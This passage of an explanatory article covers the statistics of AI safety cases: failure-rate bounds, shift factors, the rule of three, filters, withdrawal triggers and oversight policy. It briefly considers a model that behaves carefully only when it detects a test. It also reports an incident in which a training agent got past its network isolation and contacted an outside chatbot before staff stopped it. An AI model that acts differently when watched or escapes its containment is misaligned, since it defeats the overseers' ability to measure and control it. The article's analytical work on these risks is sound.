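| Forecast | Failure rate | Failures a day |
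|---|---|---|
| Measured rate | 0.5% | 50 |
| Upper bound | 0.85% | 85 |
| Upper bound, with a shift factor of 2 | 1.7% | 170 |
| Upper bound, with a shift factor of 5 | 4.25% | 425 |

The 85 comes from the data, but the 2 and the 5 are assumptions, so the last two rows are no longer 95% bounds. They show what would happen if real requests produced failures two or five times as often as the test did. The factor could also be below 1, because benchmark authors often make their prompts unusually tricky, but the company shouldn't assume that without evidence.

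Running the calculation backwards can help. If the safety case depends on there being fewer than 200 failures a day, it holds for shift factors up to 200/85, or about 2.4. The company and its assessor can then argue about whether the factor could plausibly be larger than that, which is easier than agreeing on its exact value. When evidence supports only a range, Mukundan and colleagues recommend the same approach of checking whether the proposed action would be justified throughout that range. If the company could defend releasing the model at 425 failures a day, it wouldn't matter much whether the true factor was 2 or 5.

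The 10,000 requests a day is also an estimate, which the company would get by measuring how often people ask for each kind of harm. The table also counts each request as a separate event. The company would need another forecast for attackers who keep rewording a refused request, based on how many of them eventually succeed.

### What could justify a shift factor

The company's earlier models are an obvious place to look. If it has both a benchmark failure rate and a real one for each of them, it can divide the second by the first. Suppose three earlier models had ratios of 1.4, 2.1 and 3.0. Using 3.0 for the new model sounds cautious, but if the new model is like the old ones, it is equally likely to have any of the four places in the order. There is therefore a one in four chance that its ratio will be the largest. In general, the largest of k past ratios is too low with probability

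1 / (k + 1)

Getting that down to 5% takes 19 earlier models, measured the same way and facing similar changes. Few companies have that many, so a company with three should add a margin to its largest ratio.

A limited release gives more direct evidence. Suppose the company opens the service to a small random share of users, grades 1,000 of their harmful requests, and finds 12 dangerous replies, or 1.2%. It then estimates the shift factor as 1.2/0.5 = 2.4, with a 95% interval from about 1 to 6 because both rates are based on few failures. The company no longer needs the factor for this model, though, because it can bound the failure rate from the real requests alone. The upper bound is about 1.9%, or 194 failures a day, just under the limit of 200. The factor will be useful for the next model, before it has any users.

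Research on image recognition can provide a rough check. Moving to a rebuilt test set lowered accuracy by nearly half a unit on the probit scale. The same drop would raise a failure rate of 0.85% to about 3.0%, a factor of 3.5. A range of factors from 2 to 5 therefore seems sensible to try, but this is only an analogy, because nobody was trying to get the image classifiers to do anything harmful.

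The error could also be larger than a factor of 5. OpenAI's forecasts from replayed conversations had a small typical error, but the worst was 21 times too low. An error that large here would mean nearly 1,800 failures a day. A company might reasonably plan for the typical error when the harm is mild, but it has to plan for the worst one if each failure could kill someone.

### The rule of three

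Some claims require a much lower failure rate than the chat service's. Suppose a developer wants to show that a model fails on fewer than 1 in 10,000 harmful requests. A perfect result on 2,000 prompts would not be enough, because a model that fails on exactly 1 in 10,000 would have an 82% chance of the same result.

The number of trials needed is easy to derive. If each trial fails with probability p and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. To be 95% confident that the rate is below p, the developer needs a clean result that would occur only 5% of the time if the rate were p:

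(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. Therefore

n ≈ 3 / p

Under the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. A limit ten times lower takes ten times as many trials, so a limit of 1 in 10 million would take 30 million.

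A clean run of 30,000 is also a harsh test of a good model. One that fails once in 20,000 requests is twice as safe as the claim requires, but it has only a 22% chance of getting through 30,000 trials without a failure. Larger tests that allow a few failures give the same confidence and treat good models more fairly:

| Failures allowed | Trials needed to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 | Chance that a model with half that rate passes |
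|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 22% |
| 2 | 63,000 | 39% |
| 10 | 170,000 | 77% |

The developer has to choose the row before testing. A developer who plans for no failures, gets one and keeps testing until the numbers look better no longer has 95% confidence. Retesting new versions on the same terms causes a similar problem. If 20 versions each fail on average once in 10,000 requests and their results are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one will complete 30,000 trials without a failure.

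Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. Writing 30,000 different harmful requests is expensive, so a developer might write 300 and have software reword each one 100 times. If a model handles one wording of a request safely, it will probably handle many of the others safely too. A standard correction divides the number of trials by

1 + (m − 1) × r

where m is the number of wordings per request and r is the correlation between results on two wordings of the same request. With m = 100 and a modest r of 0.1, the 30,000 trials are worth about 2,750. The rule of three then gives a limit of roughly 1 in 900, which is 11 times weaker than the developer's claim.

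Missed failures also weaken the result. If the automated grader catches only 80% of dangerous replies, the developer needs 37,500 clean trials instead of 30,000. None of these calculations includes a shift factor. A developer who expects real requests to cause failures five times as often as test requests has to show a failure rate below 1 in 50,000 on the test, which takes 150,000 clean trials.

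Real traffic would quickly supply enough requests from the right source, since the chat service gets 30,000 harmful ones in three days. But in that time, a model at the limit would give about three people a dangerous reply. That may be acceptable if the replies are insults, but not if they help people make nerve gas.

### How much weight a score can bear

Sceptics think no margin can make some of these inferences valid. Mukundan and colleagues point out that if two explanations predict the same observations, collecting more observations of that kind can't show which is right. Their examples are about people. For instance, a low test score may reflect limited ability or a bad school, and more test scores won't show which.

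The argument also applies to a model that behaves carefully only when it detects a test, since more benchmark questions can't distinguish it from one that is always careful. The rule of three would give a very low upper limit on its failure rate in tests, but its failure rate in use could be anything. A shift factor of 5 would be arbitrary because the test results contain no information about the difference between the two rates.

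Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) object in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* that most tests score one reply at a time, while harm can build up over a long conversation or through something an agent stored in its memory weeks earlier. They want safety cases to report how a system behaves over time in realistic work. They also worry that human reviewers gradually stop checking for mistakes after seeing hundreds of good answers.

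That second worry is serious for the pharmacy chain, which set its limit at 2% because a pharmacist reads each dosing answer. If 99 answers in 100 are fine, a busy pharmacist may start approving them at a glance, and then 2% is too high a limit even if the assistant hasn't changed. The chain could measure this by adding a few known bad answers to the queue. Kasneci and Kasneci's paper is a perspective with no new data, so it doesn't show how common such failures are.

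Those who would give scores more weight can answer that a safety case doesn't have to rest on a score alone. A company can use the upper bound, multiply it by a cautious factor, and add safeguards that work even when the model fails. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes this as defence in depth, which combines the model's own training with restricted access, filters and monitoring.

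An added layer of protection may help less than its test score suggests. Suppose the chat service company adds a filter that blocked 90% of dangerous replies in testing. If it performs as well in use, the 425 failures a day expected with a shift factor of 5 fall to about 43. But the test probably used a general collection of dangerous replies, while the filter will face those the model failed to identify as dangerous, which may be harder for the filter to identify too. If it blocks only 60% of them, 170 a day get through.

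The company could test the filter on the model's own failures, but the benchmark produced only 10. If the filter blocked all 10, the 95% lower bound on its success rate would be 74%, which leaves up to about 110 failures a day. To learn more, the company needs many more failures to test the filter on, so its safety team should try to provoke them and keep every one it finds.

An incident at OpenAI shows one safety layer making up for another. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the November document, says that on 20 September an agent in training got past its isolation through a misconfigured name-lookup service and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software noticed within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but staff took two and a half hours to stop the work. Monitoring caught the failure of isolation,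 although a faster or more harmful agent could have done a lot before staff stopped it. OpenAI has since built a system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

The sceptics are right about rare, catastrophic harms and about models that may be aware of tests. There, a good score should carry very little weight, and the safety case should rest on limits to what the model can reach and on evidence that those limits hold. The sceptics' argument is weaker for common harms that a company can measure, limit and fix. If a homework helper sometimes swears, a filter and an upper bound of 0.85% on the rate of swearing are a good basis for release, provided somebody checks the real rate in the first week. The pharmacy's assistant falls in between. A wrong dose can kill, but the failures are frequent enough to count, and the assistant's answers go through a pharmacist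 before reaching the customer.

### A checklist for an assessor

An assessor who has to decide whether a score can support a safety case should look for five things.

1. A sealed test. Someone other than the developer should write the questions, keep them secret and run them on the version that will go on sale. The assessor also needs proof that it is the same version. Tang (2026), in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together*, points out that outsiders currently can't confirm this, or that the transcripts they receive are complete. Operating systems have a partial answer in reproducible builds, where each component has a hash, a short code that changes if the file does. A developer could record such a code for the model, its instructions and its filters at the time of the test and again at release.
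2. A count of versions tried. The developer should hand over its log of benchmark runs. If no log exists, the assessor should ignore the benchmark score and use only the sealed test.
3. Data from a second source. At least one set of questions should come from somewhere that supplied none of the development data, such as a shop whose customers' questions the developers never saw. The assessor should see that result separately, because the ratio between the two failure rates is the beginning of an estimate of the shift factor.
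4. An adaptive attack budget. The report should state the attackers' resources and the share of them who succeeded. If nobody attacked the system, the scope of the safety case has to exclude hostile users, and a public website can't exclude them.
5. A trigger for withdrawal. The safety case should name a number that ends the permission to operate, a schedule for measuring it and a person with the authority to switch the system off.

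The trigger needs the most thought, because a badly chosen one either never fires or fires constantly. Suppose the chat service's safety case allows a failure rate of up to 1.7%, and the company grades a random 1,000 harmful requests each week. A model exactly at that limit would average 17 failures a week. Setting the trigger at 17 would be a mistake, because the same model would have fewer failures than that in nearly half of weeks.

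The company can instead withdraw the model when the week's sample no longer supports the claim. With 10 failures in 1,000, the 95% upper bound is just under 1.7%, and with 11 it is over, so the trigger is 11 failures. A model whose true failure rate is at the 1.7% limit would reach the trigger in about 95% of weeks. At a true rate of 0.5%, as in the original test, a false alarm would occur about once in 70 weeks. At 0.85%, still well within the limit, false alarms would occur in nearly one week in four. A company that finds this too disruptive can grade more requests each week, which makes the trigger more precise without making it more lenient.

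Withdrawal can also happen in stages. The pharmacy chain might first stop the assistant from answering questions about children's doses, then have pharmacists write all the dosing answers, and only then take the assistant off the website.

### What companies and governments do now

OpenAI was still working on a framework for safety cases in September 2026, when it published initial guidelines covering technical safeguards, operational practices and the investigation of incidents in which models misbehave. By November, it had added safety cases to its process for managing the most capable models.

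According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), OpenAI's models and their safeguards must now pass a safety review before moving from research to employee use, and another before public release. Outside parties also test the most capable models. OpenAI said it had delayed some models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its own safety standards. Delaying a finished model is better evidence that the reviews matter than a description of the process.

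OpenAI relies on different kinds of argument at these stages. During research, according to 日本時事新聞, the company depends mainly on isolation and monitoring because it thinks training a model to behave well can't yet prevent harm by itself. Isolation is no longer practical once employees and then the public use the model, so the company relies more on the model's good behaviour and on filters. Arguments that a model won't cause harm therefore matter most at public release, when users and requests vary most and a test score is least likely to match what happens.

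Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI makes the final decision itself. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. *Safety Cases*, written by Hilton, Buhl and colleagues for the UK AI Security Institute, argues that safety cases can help developers demonstrate safety to decision-makers, but also lists open questions about method. A regulator could use the same safety case to check whether a company has met its obligations.

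Outside checking of this kind is still voluntary at the US federal level. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to do three things by 31 December 2026: hire external auditors, form internal teams to monitor model safety, and announce roadmaps for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same date.

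The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House's description of the controls, which should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". That is a sensible priority after a summer in which several companies' models broke into real systems during tests. But a safety case would also have to cover what models tell people.

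The auditors' usefulness will depend on what the companies let them see. An auditor who receives only a finished report can check its arithmetic, but working through the five items above would require the version log, the right to run sealed questions on the release version, and a sample of real replies. California may settle some of this first. State legislators have proposed standards for AI auditors (AB 1405) and a system for independent safety assessments (SB 813), and OpenAI supports both bills. The federal agreement requires the six companies to hire their auditors by the end of the year but, as Stan notes, sets no deadline for them to finish their work.
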